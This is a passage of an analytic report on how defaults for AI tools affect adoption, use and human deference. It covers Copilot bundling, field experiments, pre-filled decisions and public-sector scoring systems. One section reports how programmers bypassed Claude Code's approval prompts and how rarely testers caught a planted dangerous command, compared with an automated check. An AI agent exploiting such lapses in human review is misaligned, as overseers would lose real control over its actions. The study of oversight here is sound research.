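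Neither case covers business plans, and an employer with a purchasing department is less likely than a household to miss a cheaper option. But the cases do show how a bundle and a default can reinforce each other. Copilot was bundled with Word and Excel, and subscribers then paid for the bundle when their plans renewed automatically. In principle, an Australian who preferred another company's AI could save A$50 by choosing the Classic plan, which left Copilot out. A subscriber who didn't know about that plan would have seen no saving from giving up Copilot, so the other company's full price would have looked like an extra expense.

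### The case for bundling

Bundles lower the total price for customers who want most of what is in them, as the Google and E7 prices show. They can also bring AI to people who would benefit from it but would never have paid for it separately. Firm A, for example, got some value from its AI and would lose that if the bundle were split. This argument doesn't apply to customers who would have bought only the office suite, because they pay more and may not notice that AI is the reason.

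Vendors also argue that AI works better when it is part of the software people already use. The CMA partly agrees, writing in its *Invitation to comment* that AI assistants bring the greatest gains where they integrate easily with existing ways of working. But integration depends on technical access to the other programs, not on selling them together at a single price. The Teams settlement treats access and pricing separately, requiring Microsoft to sell its suites without Teams and to let Teams' competitors connect to them.

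Central security is a better reason to buy for a whole organisation at once. An agent that can read files and send email is a risk to everyone, whoever set it up, and administrators can control only the agents they can see. Agent 365 is meant to give them that control, although Miller thinks it remains unclear how much organisations will get from it without further work. The need for security also doesn't explain why the tool should come in the same package as Copilot, since an organisation that uses another company's AI needs to control those agents too.

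Finally, a bundle saves work, because the customer has one contract to negotiate and one supplier to check. For a small council, this could be worth more than the discount. But much of the work saved is deciding whether and how to use the AI. When a customer buys AI separately, someone has to ask who will use it, what data it will see and whether it is worth the money, and has to ask again at renewal. If the AI is part of an office suite that nobody would consider cancelling, the customer renews the whole suite to keep the email and spreadsheets.

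## Does switching AI on lead people to use it?

Bundles and access defaults give many people AI they never asked for. Evidence on how many of them use it ranges from randomised trials to remarks on investor calls.

### Copilot's paid seats and its users

In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had sold 15 million seats, or single-person licences, for Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had more than 450 million paid commercial seats for Microsoft 365 as a whole, so about 3.3% of them included the full assistant. By July, Microsoft (2026) had over 30 million paid Copilot seats. It gave no new total for Microsoft 365 but said the total had grown 6% in a year, which would put Copilot's share between 6% and 7%.

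These figures are reliable, because a listed company has good reason not to mislead investors about its sales. But they measure purchases, and a single purchase can cover hundreds of thousands of people. NHS England, the English health service, is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff, and the accounting firm EY has deployed the E7 suite, which includes Copilot, to 400,000. Bundling probably also contributed to the growth, since customers bought millions of E7 seats in the suite's first two months.

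A seat bought by an employer works like an access default for the employee, but not for the employer, which had to decide to pay for it and usually who should get it. Copilot Chat is closer to an access default because it comes with many Microsoft licences at no extra charge. In January, Microsoft said it had "multiples more" Chat users in businesses than paid Copilot seats. Twice as many would equal about 7% of commercial seats, and five times as many would equal about 17%. Microsoft did not say how often someone had to use Chat to count as a user.

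Counts (2026) found in *AI in the Enterprise* that use of Copilot Chat was "broad but uneven" across occupations. But the study was of what people do with the tool, so it cannot show how many of their colleagues ignore it.

Free access did not quickly turn into sales. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) quotes the analyst Greg DeMichillie, who concluded from the January figure that having Office gave Microsoft little advantage in selling AI. Paid seats then doubled in six months, so his conclusion now looks premature, although the growth does not show that trying Chat persuaded the buyers.

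On actual use, Microsoft mostly publishes growth rates. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Copilot's daily users rose by nearly 50% in the quarter to September and more than fivefold in a year. As Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, points out, Microsoft did not disclose how many users that was. The growth also mixes two things:

daily users = people with access × share of them who use it on a given day

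If the number of seats doubles and people behave as before, daily users double too. The October figure may also include people using Copilot at home, because Microsoft had just merged its business and consumer versions into one product.

Microsoft also said in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* explains in footnotes how the company measured several of its figures, but for this one it cites only the earnings call, which did not define engagement. If the average covers only people who opened Copilot that week, it could be high even if many employees never open Copilot. Microsoft added that customers now take days rather than months to reach "high usage", meaning that more than 80% of their users are active each month. It did not say what share of customers reach that level.

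Digital Trends reports a much lower estimate: only 20% to 30% of people with a Copilot licence use it in a given week. This is the weakest of these sources because it attributes the range to unnamed "enterprise surveys", so readers cannot check whom they asked or when. The estimate does not necessarily contradict Microsoft's, since a minority of employees could be using Copilot a great deal.

Billing records may eventually give better evidence. Some Copilot features now consume paid credits, but only when somebody uses them, and the number of customers consuming credits grew by over 75% in the quarter to September. Millward reports that this billing was due to be switched on by default for small businesses' Copilot licences on 1 December, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. After that, the fact that billing is on will be weak evidence of what a customer wanted, but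 the credits consumed will still reflect activity.

### The Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence, though it dates from Copilot's first year. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms chose a total of 7,137 employees for an experiment, and a lottery gave about half of them Copilot for six months. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time, so most of the participants' colleagues had no access. Nobody had to use the tool. The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft, measured behaviour from the software's activity records, which are more dependable than people's memories.

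Over 90% of the employees who got Copilot tried it at least once, but the average employee used it in 41% of the weeks, and only 1.6% used it every week. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% when the licences arrived and settled at about 37% in the last two months. Even a single meeting summary counted as use.

Use also differed widely between firms, although all of them had the same product and had volunteered to try it early. At the firm with the least use, employees with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average, compared with 75% at the firm with the most. The firm someone worked for explained 25.6% of the variation in individual use. The amount of email, meeting and document work they had done before the trial explained 11.8%, and their industry explained less than a fifth as much as their firm.

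#### What changed in people's work

Before the trial, employees spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting a licence reduced this by 1.3 hours. That average includes people who hardly touched Copilot, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on regular users, meaning those who used it in at least half of the weeks. In simplified form, the method is:

effect on regular users = effect of getting access ÷ extra share of people who became regular users

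The published results imply that the extra share was about 36%, which gives 1.29 ÷ 0.36, or about 3.6 hours a week. This assumes that access saved no time for people who used Copilot less often. Some of them probably did save time, so 3.6 hours is probably too high. The 1.29-hour figure is more useful for judging an access default because it averages over everyone who received access.

The estimated time saving also depends on how it is measured. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, covered 56 firms and counted only the time people spent reading emails. By that measure, a licence saved 12 minutes a week. The later paper counted whole Outlook sessions, including gaps of less than 15 minutes between emails. Employees with Copilot grouped their email into fewer sessions, so part of the larger saving may be time they had previously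 spent on other things between messages.

Regular users also gained almost four hours a week in longer blocks without email, and they seem to have finished co-written documents faster. But they spent as much time in meetings as before, even though employees used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, while a shorter meeting requires everybody in it to agree. If so, switching AI on could change individual habits fairly quickly and an organisation's procedures much more slowly. However, shared changes were unlikely in this trial because few colleagues had access.

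#### How far the trial applies to defaults

The firms may have picked employees who were especially likely to use Copilot, which would inflate the usage figures. But according to the earlier report, most firms kept their highest-priority employees out of the lottery, because each participant had only a 50% chance of a licence. If the keenest employees got licences outside the trial, the participants may resemble the employees who would get Copilot by default.

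A more important limitation is that the trial compared people who had access with a group that mostly lacked it, whereas a trial of defaults would compare automatic access with access on request. Some people would request access, and they would probably be the ones most likely to use the tool. Changing the default should therefore add fewer users than the lottery did.

### Alibaba's suggested replies

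*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment in early 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. It covered 5,940 customer-service agents, all human employees with less than a year in the job. For 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an extra box automatically showed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, both drafted by AI for the opening stage of the chat. Agents could send a draft with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

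The agents used the drafts in 21.5% of their chats. The average of each agent's daily rate is higher, at 28.7%, probably because agents used the drafts less when handling many chats at once, and busy agents count for more in the first figure. Of the agents, 17.9% never used a draft and 6.2% used one in every chat. Use rose over the four weeks, whereas use of Copilot fell after the initial excitement.

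Counting every chat in which the AI had written something would have given a far higher figure than 21.5%. Effort probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since sending a draft took less work than typing a reply. The agents with the best customer ratings before the experiment used the drafts less than others did. They had some reason to, because when agents in the top fifth did use the drafts, their ratings fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. Low use of an AI feature can therefore reflect good judgement, and a manager who treats it as a training problem may make the service worse.

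On average, access shortened the time to identify a customer's problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and the whole chat by 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days did not change.

### What employers do after switching AI on

The firm a person worked for was the best predictor of Copilot use, so the employer's behaviour probably matters at least as much as the default setting. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain part of the difference between firms, but they had no data on either.

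A Microsoft survey points the same way. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft's new research finds an AI paradox holding companies back*, employees whose managers visibly used AI reported 17 points more value from it and 30 points more trust in AI agents. This is weak evidence about defaults. Managers may use AI most openly in teams where it already works well, and employees who report more value do not necessarily use it more. Microsoft also benefits from the finding, which lets it blame disappointing results on its customers' management.

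Many employees start using AI without their employer turning it on for them. Dillon and colleagues cite surveys by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that 41% of Danish workers in occupations where AI chatbots are especially relevant had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. The earlier Copilot report cites a figure of 27% from a previous version of this research. A follow-up found no measurable effect on the workers' earnings or hours.

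This earlier use makes the effect of a default harder to measure. Suppose an employer switches on Copilot, and 100 people begin using it every week. If 60 of them had been pasting their work into ChatGPT, the default has created only 40 new AI users. It has still moved the other 60 to a tool the employer can monitor, which may be what the employer wanted.

### A worked example with 1,000 staff

Giving everyone an AI assistant can increase access much more than use, as an invented example shows. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 staff. If it offers the assistant on request, 150 people request it and 105 of them use it every week. If it gives the assistant to everyone and lets people opt out, 950 keep their access and about 240 use it every week.

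| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | 150 | 950 |
| Weekly users | 105 | 240 |
| Weekly users as a share of staff with access | 70% | 25% |
| Weekly users as a share of all staff | 10.5% | 24% |

Under opt-out, access rises more than sixfold and weekly use a little more than twofold. Most people who would have asked for the assistant have a use for it. If all 105 weekly users under opt-in remain weekly users under opt-out, the 800 extra accounts add only 135 more, or about one in six. Automatic enrolment in pensions similarly raised participation by a lot and savings by much less.

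The table also shows that the usual measure of success, use among people with access, can mislead. An administrator who sees it fall from 70% to 25% may conclude that the new default failed, although more than twice as many people now use the assistant. The low estimates for Copilot are ambiguous in the same way. If 25% of licence holders use it each week, their employers may have chosen badly, or they may have given it to nearly everyone, including many people who would never have asked for it.

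Whether the extra users are worth having depends partly on the price. Foley gives Copilot's list price as $30 per user per month. At that price, the 800 extra accounts would cost $24,000 a month, or about $178 for each additional weekly user, compared with $43 for each weekly user under opt-in. An employer paying by the seat therefore has a good reason to make people ask for access, but that reason doesn't apply to a bundled assistant, where extra accounts cost nothing.

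The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of use. If 37% of the staff with access used the assistant each week, as in the last two months of the Copilot trial, the organisation would have about 350 weekly users, more than three times as many as under opt-in. At a rate of 6.3%, it would have only 60, fewer than the 105 under opt-in. That rate would therefore make sense only in an organisation where far fewer people would have asked for access.

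An organisation could replace these guesses by randomly giving some departments automatic access and others access on request, then comparing the share of all staff in each group who use the AI weekly. Neither the Copilot trial nor the Alibaba experiment made that comparison.

### When software chooses the model

An operating default can raise measured use more directly, because the user does not have to find or select anything. The best-known example is ChatGPT. Before August 2025, people who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, generally had to pick one from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that decides for each question whether to use reasoning.

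OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan (quoted in Willison, 10 August 2025).

Willison pointed out how few people had used the old menu. This conclusion is firmer because the launch of GPT-5 could not have affected the earlier figures. Even among paying ChatGPT users, only about one in 14 used a reasoning model on a given day. They had access to these models but had to know that one would help and which name on the menu to choose.

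The increase is harder to attribute to the router. OpenAI launched a new model at the same time, and the publicity will have led people to try it on difficult questions. Altman's figures also came within days of the launch, too soon to show whether the increase lasted. If free users could get more reasoning answers than before, that would also have raised the number, whether the router or the user chose the model.

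OpenAI also controls how readily its router uses reasoning, which takes more computing power than a quick answer. If OpenAI set the router to use reasoning less often, a smaller share of users would get it, even if what they wanted stayed the same. The August 2025 figures therefore depend on how the router was set as well as on how people responded to it. A proper test would give similar users the same models, assign some to the router and others to the menu, and follow them for several months.

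Microsoft's figure is larger but even harder to interpret. In October 2026 it said that 90% of Copilot queries used "auto mode", which chooses among models to balance quality, speed and cost. It did not say whether Copilot starts in that mode. If it does, the 90% may mostly reflect people leaving the setting alone, but if people have to select auto mode, the figure would be evidence that they like it. Microsoft gave no earlier figure, and it counted queries rather than people, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of the total.

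### When unrequested help puts people off

Operating defaults can also discourage use, because some people dislike help they did not ask for. Harari and Amir (2025) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. Full-time workers in the United States read a short scenario and imagined preparing a presentation for a client.

In the first experiment, with 761 participants, some imagined asking ChatGPT for help, and others imagined ChatGPT offering it in a pop-up message. Another two groups imagined the same exchanges with a human colleague. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help, whether it came from ChatGPT or a colleague. It also made people less willing to accept help from the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect.

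When people had asked for help, they found it more threatening from the AI than from a colleague, but they found the two about equally threatening when either interrupted them.

The second experiment, with 571 participants, compared an AI add-on for PowerPoint that offered to draft a presentation with one that had already drafted it. Participants found both more threatening than help they had requested, with no significant difference between the two. This suggests that asking permission first, the usual remedy for an intrusive feature, may not make it feel less intrusive.

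Harari and Amir argue that unrequested help suggests to people that they cannot do their job alone. Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help. But the experiments did not vary the feeling of threat separately from the kind of help, so something else, such as annoyance at the interruption, could also explain part of the result. Harari and Amir also cite research in which proactive AI support made people feel less competent, especially when the AI seemed very knowledgeable.

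These were reactions to an imagined situation, and people may get used to a real tool or find it useful enough to put up with. But in a field study that Harari and Amir cite, employees often left an assistant's proactive help unused. Microsoft has also made some concessions on unrequested AI. Digital Trends reports that Office users are getting a way to hide the floating Copilot button, and that some organisations will be able to uninstall the Copilot app from Windows.

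Even so, irritation would have to be severe to cancel out a default's effect on the number of users. In the example with 1,000 staff, opt-out produced 240 weekly users and opt-in produced 105, so an intrusive design would have to drive away more than half of the opt-out users before opt-out did worse. Such a design could still do lasting damage among people who would have chosen the assistant themselves, if their first experience of it was an interruption.

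The kind of task probably matters too. Harari and Amir chose a client presentation because colleagues and clients would judge it, and they expect people to be more open to unrequested help with routine work. Our council's clerk may be glad to find the meeting notes already written, because few people take pride in writing them. A councillor who found that the AI had already rewritten a draft speech would be more likely to try to turn the AI off.

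## Do people defer to AI when its answer stands unless they change it?

Suppose a town council buys a system that checks applications for social housing. A caseworker opens an application and finds "Not eligible" already entered in the decision box. One click confirms the entry and opens the next application. To disagree, the caseworker must change the entry and write a few sentences explaining why to a manager. The pre-filled entry is therefore a decision default.

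The same system could work as an adviser. The decision box would start empty, with the AI's view beside it, and both answers would take the same effort. Good advice should change some decisions in either version, so frequent agreement with the AI does not show that the default had any influence. Its effect is a difference:

effect of the default = agreement when the AI's answer is pre-filled − agreement when the same answer is only offered as advice

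There are several reasons to expect a difference. A caseworker who sees an answer first may then look for support for it in the application. Disagreeing takes longer than confirming, which matters when forty applications are waiting. And like an administrator who changes a vendor's setting, the caseworker may expect more blame for wrongly overriding the answer than for wrongly confirming it.

### Pre-filled answers and the effort of disagreeing

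Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, came close to measuring this difference. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about Covid vaccination in New York. Some workers got no help, others saw a list of labels suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and others found those same labels already highlighted on the answer form. Five people labelled each excerpt.

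Only 8% of the labels GPT-4 suggested were chosen by all five workers when they had no help. That share rose to at least 28% when workers saw the suggestions in a list, and to 38% when the suggested labels were already highlighted. Showing the suggestions therefore accounts for at least 20 points of the 30-point increase, and highlighting them for at most 10. When only three of the five workers had to choose a label for it to count, the overlap with GPT-4 rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format.

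Workers who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt than those who did not, so they were not simply rushing, although they also had to rate the suggestions. Their agreement was not necessarily wrong, because the task had no single right answer, but it changed the results. A majority of workers found 19 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data when they had GPT-4's list, compared with only four without AI. A health department planning a campaign could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

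Effort has a less obvious effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. A randomly chosen half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one.

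The extra work made people object less often. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra work and 66% without, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Requiring a written reason might similarly discourage both careless and well-founded objections. Whether that is acceptable depends on which mistake does more harm. For a housing office, wrongly turning away a homeless family is worse than asking an ineligible applicant for another document.

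Participants caught 82% of spelling or digit errors but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Most could evidently compare two numbers, but fewer could apply an unfamiliar definition, as eligibility decisions often require. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. People who had been more favourable to AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, but this is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey.

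### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A caseworker who is unsure can also put off the decision by asking for more documents or a colleague's opinion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to withhold an answer when unsure. In five online experiments, they asked 3,132 participants the same six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave an answer blank or say they did not know. The researchers picked details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort.

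In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined only 3%. In another, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of questions that participants declined fell from 35% to 1%. The 3% rate with advice on request left little room for automatic advice to make a bigger difference. In a similar experiment with optional advice, participants with no money at stake asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions.

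Participants with AI were also more confident and less often right. When money was not at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Some participants must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves.

With no money at stake, participants were no worse off answering wrongly than leaving a blank, so they had little reason to admit ignorance. Three of the experiments therefore included groups that earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. These participants resisted bad advice better. When it appeared automatically, they answered 14% of the questions correctly, twice the share of those with nothing at stake. But they declined only 7% of the questions, while participants with the same stakes and no AI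 declined 39%. At these average rates, participants lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and 4 cents without it.

The AI in these experiments was nearly always wrong, and few employers would knowingly install such a system. Newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. People with a reliable adviser have less reason to say "I don't know", but nobody has tested whether they say it as rarely as they did here when the advice is usually right. Participants also had to type their answers themselves. The experiments did not include pre-filled answers, which might be harder to resist.

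### Letting AI advise, draft or act

People are more cautious when they decide in advance how much an AI may do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read advice from three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, then chose one of the advisers, or none, for each new task, such as making an apology or screening job candidates. They chose none in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them.

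The comparison between advising and acting is the more reliable one, because both choices concerned the same six tasks, while the drafting choices concerned different situations. All the tasks were hypothetical, and participants chose an adviser without seeing how it would handle them. Still, if people's real preferences are similar, they would often not want a default that let AI act, and they would have to notice it and switch it off. The study cannot show how many would do so, because it had no default and participants had to choose.

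Caution can also leave people worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An adviser proposed a move that the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

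When asked which they would want in another game, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's gains. Groups in an earlier study without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Groups with the delegate did about 8 percentage points better, and groups with the adviser less than 1 point better. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10), so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

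Zhu and colleagues think players with the adviser changed or ignored good proposals because they preferred cautious, even-looking trades. Accepted trades proposed with the adviser's help created about a fifth more value than those players proposed alone. But players chose when to use the adviser, so the turns when they used it may have differed in other ways too. Following the AI made people worse off in the film questions, whereas players in this game might have gained by following it more. Measuring only how much people defer would not show whether deferring helps or harms them.

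### Poland, Spain and Kentucky

Green (2022) observes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that human oversight has become central to attempts to regulate algorithms in government. Three public systems show how differently officials can respond when a computed result stands unless they change it. All three used fairly simple scoring methods rather than modern AI, but they set up the decision in much the same way.

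Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019. Profile II gave people the widest choice of training and subsidised work, while profile III excluded them from nearly all regular programmes. A caseworker entered answers to 16 questions, and the software added eight facts from its records and used a formula to assign a profile. The caseworker could accept that profile without justification but had to justify choosing a different one.

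Staff changed fewer than 4% of the profiles, but they deferred to the software less often than that figure suggests. Some caseworkers got the profile they wanted by adjusting the answers they typed in, and the software would have recorded these cases as agreement. Nobody knows how common this was.

Caseworkers who accepted the result were not deferring to a good prediction either, because the ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. It had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. The actual shares were 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, according to HIIG, a German institute for internet research. The ministry kept the formula secret, so a caseworker who doubted a result could not find out how the software had reached it. Writing a justification also left less time for the next person in the queue.

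Spain's police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software calculates a risk level, and the level guides how much protection the person gets. Officers could raise the calculated level but not lower it, and in 2022 Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported that they kept it in about 95% of cases.

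This one-way rule makes sense if too little protection is the more dangerous mistake, but it makes the 95% hard to interpret. Officers who thought a level was too high had to leave it, so some of the apparent agreement may have been disagreement they could not record. The figure also doesn't measure how often officers left a low level unchanged when they had good reason to raise it, which is the mistake that matters most for the person at risk.

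Kentucky's judges often overrode a default based on a risk score. A 2011 state law required them to consider the score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky cases and found that bail decisions changed considerably after the law, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased, so following the score more often would not necessarily have been better.

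The Kentucky default still had some influence. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared similar cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases. This comparison separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the score, which the Polish and Spanish figures cannot do. Albright, who wrote the paper, attributes the effect to the recommendation protecting judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime.

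Judges had long experience of setting bail, firm habits and enough status to disagree, while Polish caseworkers had heavy caseloads and a ministry that wanted more control over how job centres distributed help. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, although the three systems differ in too many ways to prove it. The requirement to give a reason cannot explain the contrast alone, because both judges and caseworkers had to give one.

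### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that people change or reject, is poor evidence of whether human review works, but it is often used that way because it is easy to collect. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. Two caseworkers each review all 1,000 and override 50. Both have an override rate of 5%, even if one picked cases at random and the other found 50 real errors.

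| | Errors fixed | Right answers overturned | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrides anything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 50 overrides at random | 5 | 45 | 860 |
| 50 overrides of actual errors | 50 | 0 | 950 |

Nine in ten of the AI's answers are right, so random overrides overturn about 45 right answers and fix only five wrong ones. Both caseworkers have an override rate of 5%, but one adds 50 right decisions and the other removes 40. In general:

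final right decisions = AI's right decisions + errors fixed − right answers overturned

Overriding yes-or-no answers therefore helps only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. An office that set its staff a target of overriding 5% of answers could easily make its decisions worse.

Beck and colleagues use two rates that avoid this problem. Undercorrection is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, and overcorrection is the share of right answers that they reject. The random caseworker has an undercorrection rate of 95% and an overcorrection rate of 5%. The other caseworker's rates are 50% and 0%. Calculating either rate requires knowing which answers were right, and most offices do not have that information.

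A low override rate can also mean that people reasonably decided changes weren't worth the effort. *OmniScribble* (2026) describes a tool that animates drawings with AI. Its eight test users accepted most of the AI's proposals straight away, but five stepped in at least once. Users often accepted imperfect results because a better one wasn't worth the wait. This is a very small study of a low-stakes task, but a clerk might leave a clumsy sentence in the minutes for the same reason.

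### Approval settings for AI agents

Programming agents provide unusually detailed figures on how people treat requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool's default in March 2026 was to ask before every file change and command, so users had to make an active choice at each step.

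Many Claude Code users abandoned the default approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed, and almost half of command-line users had written their own rule letting some commands run without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data from early 2026 in which the share of sessions where users approved everything automatically rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% after about 750 sessions.

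Keeping this default took more effort than changing it, so this only seems to contradict the evidence that people stick with defaults. An employee can stay on a pension default for years by ignoring a form, but a programmer who kept Claude Code's default had to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and changing the setting took only a moment.

When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. Anthropic suspects that many were clicking by reflex, though most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Evidently they do push back when they are asked less often and the question is about the direction of the work.

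To test reviewers' attention, Anthropic planted an error in a coding study. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. "Auto mode", in which an automated check blocks risky actions and lets the rest go ahead, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

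A second check adds little when the person doing it seldom notices problems. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the low catch rate is far more informative than the 97% approval rate, because the testers who approved the command were definitely wrong.

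On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Users who had never chosen a setting moved automatically, while those who had chosen another might get a prompt asking whether to switch. Large organisations on Enterprise plans still had to opt in at first. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on similar plans.

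The change replaced an active choice with a decision default, in which the automated check's approval stands unless the user intervenes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The published figures on settings predate the change, so they cannot show how many users will go back to approving each action.

### What a test of over-reliance must measure

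A test of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output, needs correct answers that don't depend on the AI. Experts who see the AI's output before setting those answers may repeat its mistakes. When Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of workers who had seen its suggestions, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose because the workers' labels had moved towards the model's, not because the model had improved.

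The test also has to show what people would have decided without AI, because some would have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers can ask for a first judgement before showing the AI's answer, or randomly assign some people to work without it. Only the first method shows which individuals gave up their own answer for the AI's. But stating a judgement first may change how people respond to the AI, so it is better to use both methods, with separate groups for each.

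To isolate the effect of the default, a study must give some participants the AI's answers as pre-filled decisions and others the same answers as advice, then measure how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, an AI gets 90 of 100 housing decisions right. When its answers are pre-filled, caseworkers accept 88 of the right answers and correct three of the ten errors. When its answers are only advice, they accept 86 and correct five. Accuracy is 91% in both cases, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect. But the default raised the share of errors accepted from 50% to 70% and reduced the number of right answers overturned from four to two.

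Errors should also be about as rare in the test as in the job, because people may look harder when they keep finding mistakes. More than half of the figures Beck and colleagues used to measure accuracy were wrong, as were nearly all of the AI's film answers. The programmers' fading attention suggests that a short test will overstate how well reviewers do later in the day.

A reviewer may also accept an error because the job gives them no way to catch or correct it. Wagner et al. (2025) suggest asking which decisions reviewers can make, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and how far they are accountable or liable for the result. A Polish caseworker who could not see the formula might have missed errors however hard they tried, and training staff to be more sceptical would do little to fix that.

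### Asking for a human judgement first

An office could have its caseworkers decide before they see the AI's answer. They would then read the application without the answer in mind, and any difference between the two decisions would be easy to notice. They would also keep practising the skill they need to check the AI. The drawback is time, since caseworkers would still do all the work the office bought the system to save. They might also enter a quick guess to get to the AI's answer, or defend a bad first decision when the AI's answer is better.

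The evidence is limited and mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one in which they decided first and could then revise their answer. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an AI's recommendation and explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

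The coach in the bargaining game also let people go first, responding only to moves they had drafted. Groups with access to it did about 3 percentage points better than the earlier groups without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took about ten seconds to respond, which left little time to reconsider. More importantly, the AI generally played better than people did, so the game tested whether going first helps people benefit from good advice rather than whether it protects them from bad advice.

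How the office asks for the first judgement could matter too. If the form accepts only "eligible" or "not eligible", a caseworker who is unsure has to guess, and the AI's answer will either confirm the guess or replace it. A third option, "I can't tell yet", would let the caseworker record the doubt before seeing a confident answer from the AI.

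## Could defaults speed up the gradual loss of human control over institutions?

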